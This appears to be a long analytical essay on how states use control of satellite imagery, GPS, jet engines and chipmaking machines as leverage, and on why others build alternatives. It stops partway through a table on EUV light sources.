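Congress opened the satellite imagery business to American companies in 1992, and a directive from President Clinton in March 1994 made licences easier to get. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes this as an effort to put Cold War spy technology to commercial use. The American Ikonos, launched in September 1999, was the first commercial satellite to reach one-metre resolution. A State Department memorandum of June 2000 called it the best commercial system available. The United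 States was no longer the only seller, but it had regained an advantage by selling sharper images.

The United States was less willing to sell the satellites themselves. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates asked to buy one from the American firm Litton/Itek, and the State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure.

Google Earth, released in 2005, gave people who only wanted to look a free alternative to buying ordinary satellite images. But it did not create a new source of images. Much of what it showed came from American companies, and the pictures could be months or years old.

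### The power to halt imaging

Since 1992 every American company operating an imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. Each licence lets the government order the company to withhold images on national security grounds, a power called shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that these orders are largely safe from the free speech arguments Daniel Bernstein used against the encryption rules, because they go to satellite operators rather than publishers.

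When that article appeared in May 2026, the government had still never formally used the power. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The company earned money for cooperating, and the government avoided a dispute about its legal powers.

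A purchase like this works only when there are few sellers. In 2023, NPR asked Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite images at the Middlebury Institute, whether the Israeli military might buy up pictures of its positions in Gaza. He said he would try it in their place, but that so many companies around the world now sold images that buying every one would be "pretty tough".

### Israel and the two-metre limit

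American law treats images of Israel differently from those of any other country. In 1994 the American company Eyeglass announced plans for a ground station in Riyadh that would have given Saudi Arabia detailed pictures of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying, Eyeglass promised in May 1995 that its satellites would not cover Israel.

Clinton had meanwhile ordered the release of more than 860,000 spy satellite photographs taken from 1960 to 1972. On 25 June 1996 Israel's most widely read newspaper, *Yediot Aharonot*, printed one of the Dimona reactor, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, on its front page. The next day Senator Jon Kyl introduced what became the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, and Congress adopted it that September. Under the amendment, American agencies may license or release satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those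 available from commercial sources.

Regulators took "commercial sources" to mean foreign ones, so the amendment worked like the foreign availability test in export law. American companies could sell sharper images as soon as foreign companies did. But the amendment set no deadline for checking what foreign companies were selling and gave nobody the right to demand a check.

In November 1996 NOAA was ready to set the first limit on images of Israel at one metre, because it considered Russia's 2-metre film as good as one-metre digital images. In July 1998, however, the State and Commerce Departments decided that one-metre images were not "readily and reliably available" from others, and the limit became 2 metres. Ikonos could record details less than half that size, so its owner had to degrade any pictures of Israel it sold. Regulators also applied the limit to the West Bank and Gaza, which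 the amendment does not mention.

Zerbini and Fradley date the first sharper foreign images to 2012. Airbus launched its two Pléiades satellites in December 2011 and December 2012. Their images have a resolution of 0.7 metres, which software sharpens to 0.5. Within five years the satellites had photographed all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. South Korea launched Kompsat-3, with the same resolution, in 2012. Its successor, launched in 2015, had a resolution of 0.55 metres, sharpened to 0.4, but by 2017 its archive covered only 6 percent of Israel. United Nations analysts used Pléiades images to assess damage in Gaza in 2014.

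In 2006 NOAA had promised to review foreign images at least once a year and publish the results. The archaeologists found only a brief mention of one review, in 2007, which changed nothing. They suggest several reasons, including NOAA's small budget, the politics of any decision about Israel, and the companies' reluctance to annoy the government over a small market. By contrast, American companies pressed for years to relax the rules on computers and encryption. When the satellite company DigitalGlobe asked for a looser limit on images of the rest of the world, NOAA eventually lowered it from 0.5 metres to 0.25.

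Dealers also assumed that the law was stricter than it was. In early 2017 an American reseller told the archaeologists that it could not sell them Airbus images of Israel or Palestine sharper than 2 metres. It then offered them Korean images sharper than the Airbus ones. The regulators later confirmed that the amendment did not apply to resellers of foreign images.

### Two reviews with opposite results

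Zerbini and Fradley wrote to NOAA in March 2017 and got no reply, but that August the agency told its advisory committee that it would review the limit. They published their findings early in 2018. In October NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) kept the limit at 2 metres. It acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking sharper pictures of Israel but found that very few of these were for sale. Customers had to apply for the pictures, and the terms of sale often prevented them from sharing them.

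The point about sharing was partly right, because a newspaper cannot use a picture it is not allowed to print. But the point did not apply to all the images, since Google Earth was already showing sharp Airbus images of part of the West Bank, taken in November 2013. It blurred most of the Israeli territory beside them.

Fradley then turned to Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network with staff in Washington. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* presents the limit as one of many American rules that single out the region. Mimi Kirk, a member of Al-Shabaka's staff, questioned officials at the committee's meetings, and in June 2019 the officials agreed to another review. Zerbini died of cancer the following month.

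Sarah Brothers of NOAA carried out the new review. In *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, Brothers (2020) counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution sharper than 2 metres. Her office asked 16 operators and resellers for images of Israel. Five sold images sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office then tested 12 sample images, the sharpest at 0.4 metres. SpaceNews reported that the agency got its samples free this time. In July the Department of Commerce (2020) lowered the limit to 0.4 metres for both old and new images.

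A cautious official could have read those numbers the other way, since fewer than a third of the sellers had clearly said yes. The definition of availability had hardly changed, and both reviews left out companies whose own governments limited the sharpness of the images they could sell. Brothers stressed the growing number of foreign satellites, while Fradley thinks the first review was flawed and that campaigning helped bring about the second. Both probably contributed, but the published evidence cannot show how much each did.

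The limit lasted eight years after the first sharper foreign images appeared in 2012. If those images were still hard to buy in 2018, as was found that year, the delay was under two years. The eight-year figure is more accurate for a government or a UN agency, which could apply to Airbus and meet its terms. A small research team that relied on Google Earth had no such alternative for most of the period, but it was hardly the kind of user that worried Israel.

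Israeli officials still disliked the change. Amnon Harari, who ran Israel's space programmes, said it was "always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely".

In August 2023, NOAA lifted every restriction on resolution except the one for Israel, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*. The timing probably reflects licensing rules from 2020, which let the government restrict a capability for at most three years if no foreign company offered it, as Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* explains. The limit on Israel had no expiry date, and it ended only when officials made a finding that they had little reason to make.

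The remaining limit also affects images of neighboring areas. Joe Morrison of Umbra, an American radar satellite company, told Payload that if any part of an image of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt includes Israel, his company applies the limit to the whole image.

### Ukraine in 2025 and the Middle East in 2026

By 2023 the American government had dropped most of its limits on how sharp commercial satellite images could be, but it could still influence who received new images and how quickly. In March 2025, when President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the government suspended Ukraine's access to the commercial images that the United States bought and shared with it. The government could do this without using shutter control, its power to restrict commercial imaging, because it was the customer and could decide who used its account. The suspension was too short to show much about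 how well Ukraine could have managed with other suppliers.

A much larger restriction followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, reporters used images from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with about 200 satellites, to examine damage to American bases and a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and applied it to Iran as well. *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that a spokesperson said this was Planet's own decision and that no government had required it.

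In April Planet changed its explanation, telling customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet agreed to withhold images taken since 9 March, releasing them case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, the other main American provider, also limited access but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

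Compliance with the request was voluntary, but the companies had reason to agree. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study conflicts, points out that the government is their largest customer. It also issues their licences. According to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), satellite companies restrict themselves to avoid sanctions under the licensing law. Making a request also lets the government avoid the 2020 rules, under which a formal restriction should apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The 2026 limits covered Iran, the Gulf and other conflict zones for months.

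The limits probably did little to achieve their stated purpose of denying images to Iran. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies, and Iran had other sources. It had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places (Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026)). Losing an additional source may still have slowed Iran or made it less certain, but the public record does not show by how much.

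Journalists and aid groups lost more. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* opinion piece that found the limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States has no official military presence. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies agreed that nobody should want an enemy to use commercial images for targeting, but he thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent it. He guessed that the indefinite limit had more to do with embarrassing pictures.

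SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but the restoration was only partial. In late November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described limits on images of Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use them to assess harm to civilians. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

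### Why recent images keep their value

Reporters who lost Planet's pictures turned first to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, whose images are free. They used them to identify tankers and a suspected oil spill near Iran's main oil terminal, and to show how many towns Israel had destroyed in southern Lebanon. According to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), careful analysis of Copernicus data can in some cases match what high-resolution commercial images show, and its satellites return to the same place more often. But its images are too coarse to show what kind of building a missile hit or what kind of weapon was used.

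Photographing an area at 0.4-metre resolution takes 625 times as many pixels as at 10 metres, so satellites with very sharp cameras generally photograph small areas. The company Planet partly avoids this problem by flying many satellites, which together photograph most of the Earth's land once a day at medium and high resolution. Researchers can use this record to find things they were not looking for. Bellingcat, an investigative group, used it to follow ships that carried stolen grain and had hidden or faked their locations.

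Buying the same coverage one image at a time would be expensive. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. At $200 each, checking 50 sites every day for a month would cost $300,000, and Airbus might not be able to supply that many images. A newspaper can afford a few to confirm a story it already has, but not enough to search a region.

A two-week delay removes most of an image's military value but little of its historical value. The position of a missile launcher may be useless to an attacker within hours, while a picture of a ruined school is still evidence months later. Planet normally delivers images within hours. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, says the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because the two sides are still disputing what happened.

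Customers who can direct a satellite, which is called tasking, also decide what the archive will contain. If nobody orders a picture of a village for the day before an attack, nobody can buy one later. Vantor's restrictions limited both who could order new images and who could buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating.

Buyers also need to trust the images. In 2026 the Iranian government published satellite pictures of damage to American bases. *Washington Post* reporters used them in an investigation, but first had to compare them with older Planet images and images from Copernicus. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 sites. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said recent Planet images would have made the work more precise and removed any doubt about whether the pictures were real. The State Department also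 appears to rely on concerns about trust. A leaked memo reportedly warned allies that using Chinese satellite services could expose sensitive information to Beijing.

But the American advantage in speed and coverage is shrinking. Jassem (2026), in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*, quotes the industry analyst Adrian Norris, who says Chinese companies can now photograph any point on Earth several times a day in high resolution. Norris expects that within five years no country will control commercial satellite imagery.

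American restrictions may be speeding up that change. After the United States cut off Ukraine's access to satellite imagery in 2025, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. For now, that brings business to American companies, but a government that owns its satellites will no longer need Washington's permission to see the images.

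## Satellite navigation: a free signal that others still duplicated

The signal from the American Global Positioning System (GPS) is free, unlike satellite images, which governments pay for individually and can lose access to. The United States has not deliberately reduced the signal's accuracy for civilians since May 2000. Europe, Russia, China and India still paid for navigation satellites of their own.

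GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, and it needs four satellites for an accurate position. The Pentagon started the programme in 1973 and declared it fully operational in 1995. By then civilian users outnumbered military ones ten to one.

### The deliberate error

The designers of GPS planned an encrypted signal for the armed forces, accurate to about 10 metres, and an open one accurate to about 100. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference between the two, according to the US National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, changed the limit to 100 in 1983, and on 25 March 1990 switched on a deliberate error called selective availability.

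The Pentagon created most of the error by making the satellites' clocks run slightly irregularly. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the receiver's calculated distance from that satellite is off by 30 metres. The Pentagon could also broadcast slightly wrong orbits. Military receivers had keys that let them remove both errors.

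In the Gulf War, American forces did not have enough military GPS receivers, so the Pentagon set the deliberate error in the civilian signal to zero, which gave every other GPS user the better signal as well. It did the same during the first operations in Haiti.

### How correction signals undid it

A fixed receiver at a precisely surveyed point can measure the error. If it is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite but measures 21,000,045, the station broadcasts the 45-metre difference. Nearby receivers get almost the same error from that satellite, so they subtract 45 metres from their own measurements. This method, called differential GPS, also removes much of the natural error, such as delays in the atmosphere, so civilians with corrections could get more accurate positions than soldiers without them.

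| Signal | Horizontal error, 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| Civilian, with selective availability | 100 m |
| Military, as specified | 21 m |
| Civilian without it, as predicted in 1995 | About 30 m |
| Civilian without it, as measured by 1995 | 5 to 10 m |
| Civilian with selective availability and corrections | About 1 m from the best services |

By 1995 commercial and government stations offered accuracy approaching one metre in most of the world's populated areas. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were also building networks, so civilian agencies were paying to remove an error that the Pentagon was adding.

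Pentagon officials replied that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The National Research Council was not convinced. A station was cheap, took less than an hour to install and could broadcast in short, faint bursts that were hard to detect. Any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could set one up, and an enemy who only wanted to terrorize a city could do so with an error of 100 metres. The committee recommended jamming the civilian signal in a war zone instead, which would also make the corrections useless.

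Corrections restored accuracy, but they were useless without the GPS signal. When GPS became fully operational in 1995, the only independent alternative was Russia's GLONASS, which was nearing completion and broadcast a free, open signal with no deliberate error. But Russia did not replace GLONASS satellites as they failed, and only a handful were working by 2001.

### Why the United States gave up the error

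The National Research Council advised turning the error off at once and removing the feature after three years. It thought this could reassure foreign users and "potentially forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems". Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned in the RAND Corporation study *The Global Positioning System* that the United States could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS if it became an "unreliable steward". Another report that year, covered by the journalist Ramon Lopez, said the error "sustains foreign doubts" about the American commitment to GPS as a global utility.

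Congress also pressed the Pentagon. Its *Defense Authorization Conference Report* includes a ban on selective availability after 1 May 1996, which would lapse if the Pentagon produced a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces by other means. In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end the practice by 2006. He ended it on 1 May 2000, about five years after corrections had become available in most populated places. In the first hours afterwards, the Air Force measured a horizontal error of 2.8 metres, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*.

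Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said threat assessments had found that the change would have "minimal impact on national security". It also said the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a single region. Foreign governments thus learned on the same day that the signal was improving and that Washington could still block it where it chose. In September 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degrading feature, which made a return to the old policy much harder, but it kept the ability to jam the signal.

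### Why Europe built Galileo

*Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, describes a European plan with two stages. The first was EGNOS, which would send corrections for the signals of GPS and its Russian counterpart, and the second was a new satellite system. If accuracy had been Europe's only complaint, the first stage would have largely dealt with it.

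On 10 February 1999 the European Commission proposed the second stage, Galileo. It wanted to set the industry standard for the 21st century and to end Europe's dependence on American and Russian satellites "over which Europe has no control", in the words of CORDIS's *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission*. It estimated the cost at €2.2 billion to €2.95 billion.

The Commission still wanted a European system after selective availability ended. In late 2000 it called a constellation of 30 satellites "a prerequisite for the EU's independence", according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. The National Research Council had hoped to prevent a rival system, and that hope had failed, though Washington might have done better if it had acted in 1995, before the Commission committed itself.

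### American objections and the 2004 agreement

The dispute between Washington and Brussels was mostly about jamming. In a war, the United States intended to jam civilian navigation signals while still using the M-code, a new encrypted military signal it was planning. If a Galileo signal used the same frequencies, American forces could not jam it without also jamming the M-code.

Markus Kuhn (2004) wrote in *GPS versus Galileo*, a post to a timekeeping mailing list, that, as he understood it, the EU originally planned to place its own encrypted signal for governments where the Americans could not safely jam it. He called resistance to American jamming one of the main reasons for funding Galileo.

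In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers asking them to keep Galileo off the M-code's frequencies and to pass on his concerns to the transport ministers, who were about to vote on the project. The transport ministers failed to agree on 7 December. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, complained of American pressure (SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*). The letter may not have been decisive, because Europeans also disagreed among themselves about the cost. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* put the cost by then at €3.4 billion, and reported that the French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up such projects.

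Talks in Washington early in 2004 ended without a deal. An American diplomat, Charles Ries, warned that ignoring the American plan could harm NATO and would be "highly corrosive to the transatlantic relationship", according to DW's *Frequency Plan Puts Galileo on Collision Course with GPS*. The two sides signed an agreement that June. The EU moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code, and the United States agreed not to demand a veto over how Europe ran Galileo. An opinion article in The Space Review, an online magazine, called the American concession "essentially meaningless" and said Europe had given in on every major issue.

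That judgement ignores that Europe kept Galileo itself, and could now navigate if the United States switched GPS off. Europe had given up the protection that would have made Galileo hard to jam on a battlefield, which mattered less to airlines and telephone companies than to armies. The United States could still deny navigation in a war without being the only supplier, because a jammer works against any supplier's signal.

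Galileo began offering services in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the Commission proposed it.

### GLONASS, BeiDou and NavIC

The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982, eight years before the Pentagon switched on selective availability, so the error cannot have been the original reason for building the system. The Soviet armed forces could hardly have relied on an American signal, however accurate. Russia later rebuilt the constellation, returning it to full strength in 2011. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

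Woodward and Rogoyski wrote *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) in response to the sudden withdrawal of American AI services that June. They write that the "mere possibility of denial" led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. This fits the European record well. For Russia and China they cite no official statements, and both countries had military reasons to avoid depending on the Pentagon even if it had never threatened to cut anyone off.

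India built a regional system, NavIC, which uses seven satellites to cover the country and the area up to 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders. The first went up in July 2013, and India declared the system operational by 2018. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) reports that it had cost about $375 million to $380 million by March 2017, a small fraction of what Galileo cost. NavIC reduced India's dependence on an American signal but made it depend on imported atomic clocks. Six of the 11 satellites India launched have failed completely or partly, many of them because these Swiss-made clocks were faulty. After another clock stopped on 13 March 2026, only three satellites were working, one fewer than a receiver needs.

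### Did the United States refuse India GPS in 1999?

Indian accounts of NavIC often begin with the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. According to these accounts, India asked the United States for GPS data and Washington refused.

The evidence for this refusal is poor. When asked about it in January 2016, the Indian defence analyst Ajey Lele (2016) said that open sources contained no official information about it, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a *Times of India* article from April 2014, 15 years after the war, which said the United States "reportedly" denied India vital satellite information.

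The versions also differ about what India asked for. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes a request for "GPS data for enemy locations". GPS has no such data, because it only tells a receiver its own position. Drishti IAS, which coaches candidates for India's civil service examinations, says the Americans used selective availability to degrade the signal for Indian forces. But the US government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) says the error was global and "could not be applied on a regional basis". In 1999 India had the same 100-metre signal as every other civilian user. The blog Sahaas (2025) repeats the story of the refusal, but also says that Indian pilots flew missions with hand-held GPS receivers.

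India may have asked for the keys to the military signal, or for satellite photographs, and been turned down. Either request is plausible, and later writers could easily have confused it with a request for GPS. But the dates do not suggest an urgent response. Sahaas says the government approved the project in 2006, seven years after the war, while Lele dates the start of development to around 2010. Even if the story is wrong, it may have had political effects, because Indians who believe it may still support NavIC as a result.

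### Do threats of denial drive users away?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a general theory of why states would pay to replace something that works. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send messages to each other.

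Farrell and Newman argue that users stay in a network while its benefits exceed its costs. Threats raise the costs, so states that have been cut off, or fear it, start looking for ways out. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize this as "coercion invites exit". Farrell and Newman give the example of Russia, which considered alternative payment systems after Western governments threatened to exclude it from SWIFT.

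GPS fits only half of this theory. A receiver sends nothing back, so the United States learns nothing about who is using the signal and can only cut users off. Leaving GPS is also much easier than leaving SWIFT, where a bank gains little by moving unless its partners move too. Many phones, including iPhones, also use GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, so their owners have added suppliers without giving up GPS.

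The theory does explain why a free service with a good record could still be worth duplicating. Galileo's estimated cost of €3.4 billion, spread over 20 years, comes to €170 million a year before running costs. If Europe put the chance of losing GPS at 1% a year, the system would pay for itself as insurance if that loss would cost at least €17 billion. Duplicating GPS could therefore make sense even to governments that thought a cut-off unlikely, and no American promise could reduce the chance to zero while the Pentagon controlled the satellites.

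But Europe had other reasons to build Galileo, and we can't tell from the insurance argument alone how much each one mattered. Chirac's remark about vassals concerned status. In a 2003 EU white paper, the chapter *Deploy a European asset for satellite navigation, timing and positioning* promises "strong commercial and job-creation prospects", and the market was large. When Clinton ended the error, the White House expected sales of GPS applications to double within three years to over $16 billion.

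Galileo's commercial case proved weaker than its supporters had hoped. The EU had planned for a private company to run the system under a concession, but by 2007 the negotiations were in trouble and governments had asked for alternatives (European Commission, 2007). A company would have struggled to charge for a basic signal that the United States gave away. Governments kept funding Galileo anyway, which suggests that they cared more about independence, prestige or both than about profit.

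Armed forces have come closest to leaving GPS because they are the users most likely to be denied its signal. *China Has Built A Triad Of Satellites, Towers And Fibre* (2026), published by the RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for more reliable navigation, relays reports that India's forces have moved from GPS towards NavIC and Pakistan's have moved to BeiDou. India's move came at a bad time because its satellites were in poor condition. Pakistan still depends on a foreign supplier, since China provides it with military-grade signals and could withhold them in a future dispute.

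## Technologies where suppliers kept their leverage

Europe, Russia and China each built a satellite navigation system once they decided to pay for one. Spending has achieved less with jet engines, cryogenic rocket engines and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Textbooks explain how all three work, but only a handful of suppliers can make good engines, and a single company sells the chip machines. Governments that disliked depending on these suppliers have spent years, in some cases decades, trying to replace them.

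### China's fighter engines

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine, which drives the compressor. The turbine blades are among the hardest parts to make, because they spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, since hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals, and leave channels inside it for cooling air. Chandrashekar (2011) traced this technique through American and Chinese patents and scientific papers, so its principles were public, but a foundry could not learn from a patent how to cast thousands of blades without a flaw.

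The rest of the engine is nearly as demanding. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can have a significant effect, according to Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they add that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

According to Holderness in *Powering Proliferation*, China's effort to build jet engines goes back to the 1970s, when Britain sold it engine technology, and Russia helped after the Soviet Union broke up. China also built Russia's Su-27 fighter under licence until 2004, when it broke the agreement and began making its own version, the J-11. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27. The J-15, a Chinese copy of another Russian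 fighter, had so little thrust that it could take off from an aircraft carrier only with half its fuel or with four missiles.

Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion on an engine for its combat aircraft. The engine meant for its stealth fighter, the J-20, exploded in a ground test in 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017 with an older, weaker Chinese engine. In 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at China's main airshow had Russian engines again.

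Russia therefore still had something to sell long after China had copied its aircraft. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a much improved version of the fighter China had stopped making under licence 12 years earlier. Gilli and Gilli do not know why, but Chinese engineers may have wanted to study the engines as much as the air force wanted the aircraft.

Their account ends in early 2019. By 2021 China was displaying J-20s with an improved engine of its own, so its best fighter no longer needed a Russian one. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close that engine comes to American ones. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all make fighter engines, so no supplier ever had a monopoly and China could switch between them, but it took China about forty years to manage without a foreign supplier.

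China's C919 airliner still depends on engines from a joint venture between the American company GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of these engines during a trade dispute. It allowed them again in July, under a truce in which China eased its own limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets. The engine makers also sell maintenance for as long as an airliner flies. Erickson (2011) argues that large turbofans are reliable only because a worldwide system of standards, technology and technicians supports them.

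### Why stolen designs were not enough

China had unusual help in copying American fighters. Hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth aircraft. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies.

Gilli and Gilli compare China's effort to build a stealth fighter with Germany's attempt to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building battleships, and the head of its navy had obstructed research on the turbines that drove the new ship. It still caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' shells hit their targets at similar rates, 2.45 percent for the British and 2.3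 percent for the Germans. China began its work in the late 1990s. Twenty years later, its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service in 2005.

They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An American fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015. Each component has to work with the others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of components.

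An imitator now needs absorptive capacity, economists' term for the laboratories, test facilities and skilled people that let a country use what it learns from abroad. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce drew on its experience with cars to deliver a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Car factories are of little use in building a stealth fighter, which shows up on radar if three screw heads stick out, even by less than an eighth of an inch.

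The knowledge has also become harder to move. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector today could take only a small part of the knowledge abroad. Much of it is also tacit. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them, which helps explain why it went to such trouble to buy Toshiba's machines.

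MacKenzie and Spinardi take the argument furthest, suggesting that if designers stopped making nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them. The United States had a similar problem on a smaller scale with Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads. It tried to make Fogbank in the 1990s and again in 2005, but failed repeatedly because it had few records and most of the experienced staff had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

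Gilli and Gilli offer the F-22 as similar evidence. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and six years later the Air Force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 of the aircraft. The example is weaker than Fogbank because much of the money would presumably go to tools, factories and suppliers, which a country can lose without losing the knowledge of how to build the aircraft.

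Critics have questioned how widely the argument about tacit knowledge applies. A 2019 column in The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, accepts it for the most advanced weapons but points out that many of the technologies whose spread worries governments, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. The basic centrifuge is also one of these easier technologies, and most states can now build one. Weapons programmes also need more than tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including bomb material and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Libya failed with its centrifuges at least partly because it lacked such institutions.

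Germany and China also started from different positions, which weakens the comparison between them. In 1906 Germany was already building battleships and had Krupp, a steelmaker whose armour was better than Britain's. By the 1990s China had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China therefore spent some of its twenty years catching up, and would have done so even if fighters had not become more complex. Gilli and Gilli can reply that China also had a much larger budget and far more stolen information, which ought to have compensated. With one case on each side, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

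They also understate China's saving. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, which is a saving of 16 to 30 percent rather than the 14 to 20 percent they report, although the J-20 is the worse aircraft.

Gilli and Gilli claim that a rising power cannot catch up in a fraction of the time, or at a fraction of the cost, that the leader needed. They do not predict that China will fail. If they are right, a supplier of complex technology gets a long lead but not a permanent one. A follower also doesn't always need to match the leader, since a fighter that would lose to an F-22 can still be good enough against most other aircraft.

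### The only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and directs the light with mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second.

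The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each contains hundreds of thousands of components and draws on more than 800 partners, according to *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the lasers, respectively. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. Anyone who wants to replace ASML therefore has to replace its main suppliers too, and several of those are choke points themselves. The American components also give Washington grounds to claim a say in where the machines go.

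The light source alone took many years to develop. A factory needs a powerful source because a weak one exposes too few wafers an hour to pay for the machine. The table combines figures from DonanımHaber and from Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

| Year | Light source | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ASML's demonstration machines | About 10 watts |
| 2012 | Cymer, in early ASML machines | Up to 11 watts |
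| 2013 | Cymer | About 40 watts |
| 2014 | Gigaphoton, Japan | 118 watts in a 10-minute test |
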